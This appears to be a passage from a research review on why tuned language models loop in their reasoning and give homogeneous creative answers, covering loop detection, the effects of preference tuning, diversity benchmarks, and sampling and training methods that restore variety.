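Greedy decoding turns a slight preference into a repeated choice. With greedy decoding, the model visited its most-used path almost 12 times on average and reached the goal in 44% of tests. At the higher temperatures, it visited that path only about twice and succeeded 99% of the time. At a temperature of 1, its walks were as short as those in the training data. Raising the temperature helped much more here than in the risk-aversion experiment because the underlying errors were small. These figures come from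 a corrected version of the paper, for which Pipis and colleagues retrained the graph models after finding a fault in how they had handled padding.

Errors in learning may explain only part of the looping. Greedy decoding also contributes, because it is deterministic and the task calls for trying different options. Even a perfect learner would face an exact five-way tie on every visit, and it would loop forever if greedy decoding always broke the tie the same way.

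OpenThinker3-1.5B showed a similar pattern when it had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. After setting aside the last digit, the model still required the remaining seven to add up to 36, the total for all eight. This would make the last digit 0, which isn't allowed. The model noticed the contradiction, started over and made the same mistake several more times.

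The researchers cut the response off at the first contradiction and sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. QwQ-32B, the teacher, corrected the mistake in all 50, and the student corrected it in 19. Later in the same response, the student got stuck listing sets of three digits that add up to 17. When QwQ-32B continued from that point under greedy decoding, it got stuck too. A long stretch of confused text may therefore cause even a more capable model to loop.

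### Loops of meaning

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan and colleagues studied what happens before a reasoning model starts repeating exact sentences. They represented each sentence by the model's average internal activity while writing it, then sorted the sentences into 200 clusters. Sentences in the same cluster tend to play similar roles, such as expressing doubt or proposing to reread the problem. In the looping answers they examined, the sequence of clusters began to cycle while the model was still changing its wording, before it repeated exact sentences.

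These loops usually begin when the model can't solve the problem but keeps trying. It writes "Wait" or "But", makes another attempt, and returns to an idea it has already rejected. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping answers with 50 others and found that such words were unusually frequent just before exact repetition began and received an unusually large share of the model's attention. They conclude that this attention drives the loop, but it could equally be a symptom, since a model that is stuck for any reason will write more words of doubt.

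Number loops start differently. A long calculation can produce a run of zeros or a repeating decimal, which fills the recent context with the same digits. The self-reinforcement that occurs in base models can then keep the digits repeating.

To detect statement loops early, Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a model's internal activity during loops from its activity during normal reasoning. The classifier gives each new sentence a score $x_i$, and the detector keeps a running total:

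$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here $r$ is the average score in normal text. Suppose $r$ is 0.2 and four sentences score 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0. The total after each sentence is then 0, 0.7, 1.3 and 2.1. A single high-scoring sentence raises the total only briefly, but a run of them keeps raising it. The detector raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

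Across eight reasoning models, the detector caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before exact repetition started, with an average lead of about 37 to 51 sentences. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of answers that never looped. Some of the early detections may therefore have been due to chance, because any alarm counts as a success if a loop happens to follow.

The false alarms would matter more in normal use than in the test, where about half the answers looped. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers loop, and the detector catches 74% of them and wrongly flags 24% of the rest. It would raise 37 correct alarms and 228 false ones, so about one alarm in seven would be correct.

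Some loops repeat the same ideas without ever becoming exact repetition, including much of the doom looping in the larger Gemma 4 models. A model could generate thousands of tokens trying to name one television episode, proposing a title, rejecting it and announcing a fresh start. The test for exact repetition missed many of these answers because the wording kept changing. Lazaridis and colleagues think the model lacks the fact it is looking for, but their experiments don't establish this.

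Google's Gemini produced a public example of looping in 2025. According to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* (2025), it repeatedly failed to fix a coding bug, then wrote that it was a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet and a growing series of universes. It ended by repeating "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* (2025) quotes Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, who on 7 August called the behavior an "annoying infinite looping bug". He said Google was working on a fix but didn't explain the cause. Gemini's reported answer fails to make progress, then varies one idea, then repeats itself exactly, which is the same order Duan and colleagues describe for statement loops. We can't tell from this answer how often Gemini did this or which part of its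 training was responsible.

### What does preference tuning contribute?

Preference tuning could reduce looping, because a judge will usually prefer an answer that finishes to one that repeats itself until it is cut off. But training can penalize only the loops that appear in the judged answers. If those answers are short or sampled at a high temperature, they may contain hardly any loops, and the model could still loop with greedy decoding.

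*LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* describes how Liquid AI, a company that develops small language models, designed its preference data to avoid looping. The developers generated six answers per prompt from the SFT model, one with greedy decoding and five with random sampling. Whenever an answer looped, they used it as the worse answer in the pair, regardless of its score from the judge. They measured looping after each stage on their own set of prompts.

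| Stage | Answers that loop |
|---|---|
| Mid-training, before SFT | 15.74% |
| SFT | 14.98% |
| Preference tuning | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.36% |

SFT barely changed the rate, and preference tuning removed about 71% of the remaining loops. In another of its models, Liquid AI reduced looping on hard mathematics and coding prompts from 10.2% to 1.4% with preference training aimed at the token that starts a loop. These are the developer's own figures, but they are good evidence that preference tuning can teach a model not to loop. They don't show what preference tuning does without looping answers selected for its data. The last stage also penalized repetition, so its further reduction in looping isn't evidence about ordinary reinforcement learning.

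Preference tuning could also make loops more likely by sharpening the model's probabilities, which has an effect like lowering the temperature. In the graph task, the student returns to the start 30% of the time at the junction. Squaring all its probabilities and rescaling them raises this to 48%, even with the temperature left at 1. But sharpening helps when the correct path is already the most likely choice. If the correct path has a probability of 0.7 and going back has 0.3, the same operation raises the correct path to about 0.84. Sharpening could therefore reduce loops on easy problems and increase them on hard ones.

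Evidence from reinforcement learning without human preferences is mixed. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which is Phi-4-reasoning with a small amount of added reinforcement learning, looped about as often as the original (45% compared with 43%). Pipis and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could even cause risk aversion, because it resembles training a model on the best of several of its own attempts. The model may be unable to learn the hard steps that made those attempts succeed.

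*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the design of the reward affects looping. It trained Qwen3-8B with rewards based on a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer, and sampled 960 answers to the 2025 AIME problems. It defined looping broadly, counting any answer with more than 20 self-correcting phrases, repeated step headings, or duplicates making up over 10% of its paragraphs.

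| Training | Answers that loop | Self-correcting phrases per answer | Accuracy when looping | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 56.8% | 0.9 | 25.9% | 16.1% |
| Rubric rewards | 48.1% | 25.4 | 24.2% | 53.4% |
| Step-by-step rubric rewards | 26.5% | 14.8 | 42.5% | 52.8% |

Ordinary rubric rewards reduced the total only slightly but greatly increased self-correction, so they seem to have replaced one kind of repetition with another. Rewarding individual steps reduced both looping and self-correction. But the definition of looping is broad. Before this training, the answers that counted as looping were right more often than the others, so many of them can't have been stuck in endless loops.

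None of these experiments isolates the effect of ordinary preference tuning. The Gemma 2 comparison combines every stage between the base model and the finished assistant, Liquid AI penalized loops on purpose, and the reinforcement learning experiments didn't use people's preferences as the reward. A direct test would be to tune one SFT model on ordinary preference pairs and count loops before and after, with the same prompts, temperature and length limit. Tuning a second copy on the same pairs, minus those that contain loops, would show whether any reduction came from penalizing loops and whether sharpening made the problem worse.

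## What happens to stories, jokes and other open-ended answers?

Jentzsch and Kersting found ChatGPT's stock jokes by collecting many answers to the same request. Researchers have since used this method to study metaphors, stories and other open-ended answers from many more models.

### One metaphor for time

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from people's real conversations with chatbots and called the collection Infinity-Chat. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time and sampled 50 answers from each, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p threshold of 0.9. They plotted the embeddings of all 1,250 answers in two dimensions and found two prominent groups. The answers in the larger group compared time to a river, and those in the smaller one compared it to a weaver.

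They also measured how similar the answers' embeddings were on 100 of the requests, where a score of 1 means that two embeddings point the same way. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

Different models sometimes used the same wording. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

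The study compares finished models, so it can't separate the effect of preference tuning from the effects of the training text or earlier tuning. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the answers are alike because of pretraining data, alignment, memorization or training on other models' output.

### Is 0.8 a lot?

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models and reanalyzed answers from 43 of the models in the original study. The researchers had a language model label what each answer compared time to, because two-dimensional plots of embeddings leave out most of the variation.

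| Time compared to | 15 newer models (750 answers) | 43 original models (2,150 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

Some answers used several metaphors, so a column can add up to more than 100%. One metaphor dominates the labels, and many others appear rarely. The weaver is too rare to count as a second main group.

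With this correction, the answers look even more alike. Among the 617 answers from the newer models that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. Two of these answers picked at random would therefore match at least 72% of the time, which gives an effective number of metaphors below 1.4, even though the answers come from 15 different models. But time is an extreme case. Across the twelve topics tested, which included love, travel and food, each model's answers were on average most alike for time.

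The more important objection is that the similarity scores have no matched baseline, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Their only point of comparison is that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, which they offer as a reference for the scale. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher, because they share a subject and usually a length and a tone.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, so a score of 0.8 doesn't prove that two answers share an idea. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The sameness is real, because that rate is two to three times what it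 would be if every pair contained different ideas.

The evidence that models resemble one another has a similar weakness. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight different models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the 50 would come from about 22 models if the models were indistinguishable. All 50 would come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answers, so eight is some way from either extreme.

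Neither study has human answers to compare with. People have likened time to a river since Heraclitus, so a hundred human writers might often choose that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small group of paid online writers, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models.

### One model and eight people

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from both models and people. Its 1,100 requests include 100 that the researchers wrote, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "List a capital city in Africa", and 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Twenty models answered each request ten times at a temperature of 1, and eight of the researchers answered the team's own 100.

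One request was to name a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains. The paper prints five of GPT-4o's answers: Silver Mist, Silvermist, Silvermist again, Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. The eight people suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg.

The researchers counted two answers as different if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one answer. The researchers judged 1,100 pairs by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to judge further pairs. On the other 100, the classifier agreed with the researchers 79% of the time according to the main text, or 71% according to an appendix. The counts are therefore rough, but the differences between models are large.

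On average, GPT-4o gave 2.9 different answers in ten tries, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. The eight people's answers varied more than those of most of the leading models. All eight worked or studied at the same university, so people in general would probably differ even more.

Larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

| Model | Different answers in ten | Usefulness of the ten answers |
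|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The last column takes quality into account. A reward model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and a repeated answer scores zero. Later answers count for less, on the assumption that the user has an 80% chance of asking for another each time. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score about 2.2, while a model that gave ten different answers, all rated 4, would score 4.

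This column shows that small models differ in how useful their varied answers are. The smallest Llama gave the most varied answers in the test, but its usefulness score was low because many of them were poor. The smallest Gemma had the highest usefulness score of all 20 models.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues didn't test why a model's size should affect how varied its answers are. A larger model may learn the preferred answer more exactly, and a smaller one may add variety by making mistakes, but these are guesses. The pattern also has exceptions, as the largest Llama gave more varied answers than the 70-billion-parameter one, and GPT-4o's were more varied than GPT-4o mini's. The Llama models come from three different releases, so they differ in more than size.

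The models in this benchmark date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer work has similar results. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had models write stories that begin "Once upon a time". Among models tuned to follow instructions, larger ones generally wrote less varied stories.

When asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers the paper prints, while eight people named eight different cars. But each person would probably name the same car if asked again. The benchmark therefore tests whether one model is as varied as a group of people, which is a harder standard than being as varied as one person. A user who wants advice may prefer the consistent answer.

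Wenger and Kenett made a similar comparison using standard creativity tests in a 2026 study. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), they found that models' answers were substantially more similar to one another than people's answers were, even after they controlled for differences in how the answers were structured.

### Second left at the bakery

In Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!", the narrator is lost on the way to the station and asks a policeman for directions. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the story up to the policeman's reply and sampled 100 continuations at a temperature of 1. None resembles Kafka's ending. The policeman tells the narrator to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark.

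A reader who saw only one of these continuations might like the bakery detail. Xu, Jojic and colleagues call such repeated details echoes and score how common they are. They cut a story off at successive points, had a model continue it many times from each point, and asked GPT-4 how many of the continuations contained the same plot event as the original. The score is based on the negative natural logarithm of that share, so an event gets about 0.7 if it appears in half the continuations and 4.6 if it appears in 1%. Continuations from early in the story carry more weight, because an event that a model produces from little context is more of a cliché.

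They applied the score to 100 stories. The models' stories often consisted of plot events that recurred across continuations, including the other model's, while events in people's stories rarely recurred. The score agreed moderately well with people's ratings of how surprising each passage was.

However, the score compares every story with what models write, so it shows that models seldom come up with the plots that people do, but not how much people's plots resemble one another.

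Hamilton and Mimno (2026, *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*) counted words instead of plot events in 20,000 stories that four small current models wrote in response to simple requests such as "Write a story". At least one of just 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

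The obvious explanation would be that the training text contains many lighthouse keepers called Elias. The researchers checked this with Olmo 3, one of the four model families, because its training data is public.

| Uses per million words | Models' stories | Recent novels | Fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data | Fiction in Olmo 3's later training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
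| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The names are more common in the later training data than in novels or web text, but far rarer than in the models' own stories. About 3,000 of the 79,000 stories in that data contain any of the 11 words. The share rises from 3.0% of the stories used for SFT to 8.0% for DPO and 10.9% for reinforcement learning.

Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a few examples had a disproportionate influence. They speculate, without testing the idea, that tuning steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the rest of the stories, and toward whatever is safest.

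Many of the training stories answer specific requests, such as fan fiction about a particular cartoon, where no one would expect Elias to appear. If the 11 words are much more common in answers to vague requests, a model that writes about Elias when someone simply asks for a story may be imitating its training examples more closely than the overall figures suggest. Typicality bias, at least in its simple form, explains these names poorly because they are so rare in the text that base models learn from.

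### Closer to a model than to each other

A fairer comparison needs several human stories written from the same prompt. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post ideas and others reply with stories. Thennal and Hatzel chose 44 prompts and two human stories for each, posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer had much chance to borrow from the other. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, then wrote two stories for each prompt.

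The researchers took one story as a reference and asked which of two other stories had a more similar narrative. People judged 100 of these comparisons. For the full set of 53,240, GPT-5 broke each story into its themes, actions and outcomes, and an embedding model compared the results. This method agreed with the human judges 82% of the time.

Suppose a story by Claude is compared with another story by Claude and a story by someone else. If Claude's two stories were no more alike than any others, its other story would be the closer match half the time. For most of the larger models, the model's own story was closer 80% to 90% of the time. When the first story was by a person, a story that another person had written from the same prompt was closer than a model's story only 30.8% of the time.

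This is what one would expect if models write something like an average story. If human stories lay on a circle and a model's stories sat at its center, every human story would be one radius from the model's. Two random points on the circle are more than one radius apart two thirds of the time, so a human story would be closer to another human story than to the model's only about 33% of the time. Thennal and Hatzel similarly describe the leading models as converging on a generic "mean" narrative.

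Part of the gap again comes from comparing a group with an individual, because two different people wrote the human stories while one model wrote both of its own. But stories from different models were also alike. When human judges compared a reference story by one model with a story by a different model and a story by a person, they picked the other model's story as more similar to the reference 91% of the time.

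The study also included three versions of Olmo 3, and the SFT version's stories were less alike than those of the versions after DPO and reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the finding by Karouzos and colleagues that Olmo 3's stories had lost most of their variety by the end of SFT. Thennal and Hatzel's comparison begins after that loss because they left out the base model, which couldn't write coherent stories of the right length.

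### Patterns that survive a change of subject

Stories can have different characters and plots and still follow the same pattern. A model could write three stories, about a shipwreck, a divorce and a lost dog, that all start with the weather and end on a note of hope. Their embeddings would be far apart because their subjects differ.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found that a model's stories became less varied in how they open and how their emotions rise and fall, even when training used methods meant to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training amplifies slight, unintended signals in the preference data. If raters slightly preferred hopeful endings, for example, the model could learn to end every story that way, and a method that rewards varied words or embeddings would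 not prevent it.

The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* describes tuned models that keep writing rhymed poetry even when explicitly asked for unrhymed poetry. It doesn't measure how often this happens or show which part of training causes it.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used 25 measures to separate what models say from how they say it. How similar people found two answers depended on both. Embeddings of whole answers captured the content only partly and the form barely, so there is reason for caution about the similarity scores in *Artificial Hivemind* too.

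The paper also compared models at different stages of training. It found that models acquire their patterns of form and content during SFT, and that preference tuning then changes some of these patterns without making everything more uniform. This suggests that preference tuning doesn't cause every recurring pattern in a model's stories.

### Better one at a time, and changing over time

Stories that resemble one another can still be good, as the Olmo 3 comparisons suggested. Thennal and Hatzel also cite studies in which people found models' prose more pleasing than human writing. Xu, Jojic and colleagues think this helps explain why researchers disagree about whether models are creative. A judge who has read one story by a model may find it original, while one who has read fifty will notice repeated details such as the bakery.

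*Narrative Flattening* (2026), however, cites a 2025 study by West and Potts in which base models did better than their tuned versions on tasks that require unpredictability, including creative writing. Whether tuning improves a story therefore depends partly on whether the judge values polish or surprise.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that newer models generally make more varied factual claims in their answers. The answers were still less varied than web search results, and smaller models gave more varied information than larger ones. The study did not test fiction, so a model that gives a wider range of facts about lighthouses could still name a character Elias in every lighthouse story.

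*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, by contrast, found that among models from 2024 to 2026, answers from the same model had become more alike, but answers from different models had not. This is evidence against the idea that all models are converging on a single way of writing. Asking the same model again may therefore have become a less useful way to get variety, while asking a different model has not.

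### Do people who write with models become more alike?

Whether a model makes the world's writing more uniform depends on how many people use it and whether they follow its suggestions, as well as on how repetitive it is. If everyone relied on the same model, writing could become more uniform even if that model were no more repetitive than an ordinary author.

Suppose writers working alone choose evenly among 100 story ideas, so any two of them have a 1% chance of picking the same one. Some writers then take their idea from a model that draws from the same 100. The table shows how often two writers would end up with the same idea.

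| The model chooses evenly among | 10% of writers use it | 50% use it | All use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 idea | 2% | 26% | 100% |
| 5 ideas | 1.2% | 6% | 20% |
| 100 ideas | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The rows differ in how collapsed the model is, and the columns in how many people use it. Writers become uniform only if the model is collapsed and many of them use it. A model that produces only five ideas might seem reasonably inventive to any one user, but if everyone used it, two writers would have the same idea 20 times as often as before. Real writers change what a model gives them, which would lower all these figures.

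*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an online experiment in which people wrote short stories, some with the option of getting ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with this help as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers benefited most. But the stories written with help were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

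Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer gains by using the model, but the group produces a narrower range of stories. The experiment is good evidence that access to a model's ideas causes both effects, because it compares writers with and without that access. It doesn't show that preference tuning causes the narrowing, since an untuned model could also make stories more alike by giving every writer ideas from the same source.

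Xu, Jojic and colleagues describe another experiment, in which each person who used a language model came up with ideas as varied as those of people working without one. Across the group, however, the ideas were significantly less varied, which a writer could not tell from their own list alone.

A study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 examined writing outside controlled experiments like these. According to Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), it analyzed more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers and political speeches. Variation in writing style dropped sharply at about the time ChatGPT came out, and language kept getting less complex as more people used such models. The overall meaning of the texts did not change in the same way.

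The timing alone can't prove that ChatGPT was responsible, since other things may have changed at the same time. In the study's other, more direct test, the researchers had language models edit writing by people who had filled in a questionnaire about their personal traits. The researchers could infer the writers' traits less accurately from the edited text than from the originals.

Style became more uniform while meaning did not, which may seem surprising because tuned models tend to express much the same content in different words, as the Olmo 3 results showed. One possible reason is that people often supply the content themselves and ask the model only to write or polish it. The finished text then takes on the model's usual style but not its usual plots. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, by contrast, the model supplied the ideas.

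## What makes samples more varied, and what stops loops?

To get more varied ideas, a user can change the sampling settings, ask in a different way, or use a model whose training rewards variety. These methods don't target loops, which have separate remedies.

### Why a higher temperature helps so little

When janus raised the temperature on the question about bugs, the answers turned into nonsense before they became varied. Banayeeanzade and colleagues explain this by separating validity (the chance that an answer is acceptable) from diversity (how evenly the model spreads its probability over the acceptable answers).

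Suppose an answer has ten points at which only the two most likely tokens are acceptable, and each token is a tenth as likely as the one ranked above it. At each point, the two acceptable tokens then get 90% and 9% of the probability, and all the wrong ones share 1%.

| Temperature | Acceptable answers | Variety among them, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 62% | 10% |
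| 2 | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | 9% | 50% |

The last column compares the effective number of acceptable answers, calculated from their entropy, with the 1,024 possible ones. No temperature in the table gives both mostly acceptable answers and much variety. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that this holds in general for distributions that fall off at a steady rate, because a temperature low enough to keep most answers acceptable makes variety shrink exponentially with the number of choices in the answer.

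They checked this by asking Olmo 3 for strings of random digits, where every acceptable answer is known and should be equally likely. The trade-off worsened as the strings went from two digits to four.

The example assumes that acceptable tokens always rank above wrong ones. When they do, the sampler can raise the temperature and discard everything below the last acceptable token. This works for some requests. When Llama 3.1 8B had to name a random US state, a rule that was given the number of acceptable tokens at each step, and kept that many from the top, achieved perfect validity and variety. Ordinary rules such as top-p did worse because they cut without that information.

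Stories are harder because acceptable and unacceptable tokens are mixed together far down the ranking. The researchers showed this by adding one candidate token at a time to an unfinished story, letting the model complete each version greedily, and having a judge model decide whether the result made sense. They then tried a filter that allowed only tokens that passed this check, using it for just two tokens of each answer. With the filter, the average embedding distance between answers was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary rule, which keeps a fixed number of top tokens, and 0.25 for both top-p and no cutoff. Each rule ran at its best settings that kept at least 80% of answers acceptable. The results varied a lot, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but they suggest that the model can produce varied stories that its ranking makes hard to reach. The filter is impractical because it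 has to complete and judge a whole text for every candidate token.

### Asking for several answers at once

Users can change the request, even though they can't change how a model ranks tokens. Verbalized Sampling replaces "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues argue that a tuned model still gives the most typical response, but that the most typical response to this request is a varied set. They also expect the stated probabilities to resemble the answers' frequencies in the pretraining data. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed the US states with probabilities, its average probabilities over ten attempts were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text. It mostly named California or Texas when asked directly for one state.

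Zhang and colleagues report that the method makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking directly. They used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, and collected 30 answers per prompt from several commercial and open models. The table gives the average embedding distance as a percentage.

| | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
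| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

A plain list provides most of the improvement, ranging from 59% of it for stories to 89% for jokes. But when people rated pairs of stories from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), most of the gain came from adding probabilities. The average rating was 2.74 with direct requests, 2.76 with plain lists and 3.06 with Verbalized Sampling. For jokes, the plain list raised the average from 1.83 to 2.93, and adding probabilities raised it only to 3.01.

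In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found even less benefit from the probabilities. They asked two models to list every answer they could, with or without a probability for each, and measured coverage, which is the total quality of all the different answers divided by the highest possible total. The table shows coverage after 50 answers.

| Questions and model | Plain list | List with probabilities |
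|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions, Llama 8B | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| Short factual questions, GPT-4o | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Open-ended requests, Llama 8B | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| Open-ended requests, GPT-4o | 11.0% | 8.7% |

The open-ended scores look low partly because a perfect score requires 200 different, excellent answers, so 50 answers can score at most 25%. Liu and colleagues also gave the model the original Verbalized Sampling wording as a general instruction. On the open-ended requests, this wording did about as well as the same instruction without probabilities.

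These results don't flatly contradict the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones, while Liu and colleagues tested one small model and one that was already old. The studies also used different measures and list lengths. Both support asking for a list, but the case for also asking for probabilities is much weaker.

### A list is one completion

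The items in a list are not independent samples, which affects how to read the scores. Zhang and colleagues' 30 answers came from six lists of five. If a model wrote the same five different jokes in all six lists, 83% of the answer pairs would still contain two different jokes, even though six users would have received the same list.

A program can turn a list into a single answer by picking one item at random. Answers from separate requests are then independent again, and the model with five fixed jokes has five effective answers instead of one. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they had models play a person deciding whether to donate to charity. At each turn the model proposed several replies, and a program chose one. The resulting donations matched real people's more closely than when the model was asked directly. If a program always picked the first item instead, much of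 the benefit could disappear.

Asking for a list of answers, as Verbalized Sampling does, seems to recover some of the variety that tuning suppresses. In a test on poems with Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter family, the base model scored 45.4 for variety. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed near 30 at each tuning stage. The tuned model could therefore still write poems that it almost never produced when asked for just one, though the prompt didn't restore all of the base model's variety.

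Asking for many answers in one request makes them more varied but lowers their quality. Liu and colleagues compared asking for one answer at a time with asking for all of them at once, using a randomly chosen model for each request. Asking for all of them at once raised the number of different answers among 50 from 13.7 to 27.8, but average quality on a ten-point scale fell from 4.9 to 3.7. Answers later in a list were worse than earlier ones. On another set of requests, the answers in lists were about two thirds shorter. Zhang and colleagues also saw some loss of quality with short lists, mostly in smaller models. Quality improved when larger models reasoned before listing or gave their lists over several turns.

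Choosing the model separately for each request can also increase variety. Liu and colleagues compared 18 open models and found that none was best on most requests. Using the best model for each request would have given 33.0% coverage, compared with 23.8% for the best single model. Their router, a small program trained to predict which model to use, reached 26.3%. On a different set of requests, it was not clearly better than the best single model.

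That best single model was a version of OLMo 2 with only a billion parameters. It gave 42.6 different answers out of 50, with an average quality of 3.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 24.2, with an average quality of 5.0, and had lower overall coverage. A user who will read only three answers would probably prefer Claude's, but coverage is more useful when a program will sort through all 50.

### Choosing different preference pairs

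*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* tested two kinds of prompt meant to make stories more varied without retraining the model, using models with up to 72 billion parameters. One had the model sketch ideas first, and the other asked for several stories at once. Even with these prompts, the tuned models' stories were less varied than the base models' stories. Several methods are therefore designed to prevent this loss of variety during training.

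*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes which answers go into the preference pairs. The model writes a pool of answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The method then picks the rarest of the answers that score well enough as the preferred answer, and the most common of the low-scoring ones as the rejected answer. Training then proceeds as in ordinary DPO.

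Suppose ten of a model's 16 jokes meet a minimum score, and nine of those ten are the atoms joke. Ordinary selection would probably use the atoms joke as the better answer, since it has nine chances to score highest. The method from Lanchantin and colleagues uses the tenth joke, even if its score is slightly lower, and they report more variety at about the same quality. That result depends on where the developer sets the minimum score. If it is too low, training rewards answers for being odd, and if it is too high, only one kind of answer may be left.

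### Changing the objective

Soft preference learning, which Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell proposed in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), changes the KL penalty instead. The penalty does two jobs. It discourages answers that the reference model finds unlikely, and it rewards the tuned model for keeping its own entropy high. Ordinary tuning gives both jobs the same weight, β. Soft preference learning gives entropy a separate weight, α, and the ideal model becomes

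$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

When α equals β, this is the usual formula. A larger α has the same effect as the entropy bonus that GX-Chen and colleagues analyzed. In the earlier example with three answers and a β of 0.05, an α of 0.1 gives the same probabilities as that bonus and raises the effective number of answers from 2.1 to 2.7.

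The new formula is the ordinary optimum raised to the power β/α, so in the ideal case the method applies a temperature of α/β to whole answers. The usual temperature setting flattens each token's probabilities separately, without accounting for the text that follows. Slocum and colleagues found that their method balanced quality and variety better than the usual setting did.

Flattening still makes bad answers more likely. Suppose one answer's reward is 0.2 lower than another's, and the reference model gives them the same probability. The worse answer is about 2% as likely as the better one with ordinary tuning, and about 14% as likely with an α of 0.1.

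MARA, the method from GX-Chen and colleagues, avoids this by treating good and bad answers differently. The formula for the ideal tuned model shows how much extra reward a rare answer needs to become as likely as a common one. MARA picks a good answer that the reference model often gives, which it calls the anchor, and adjusts the reward of every other good answer:

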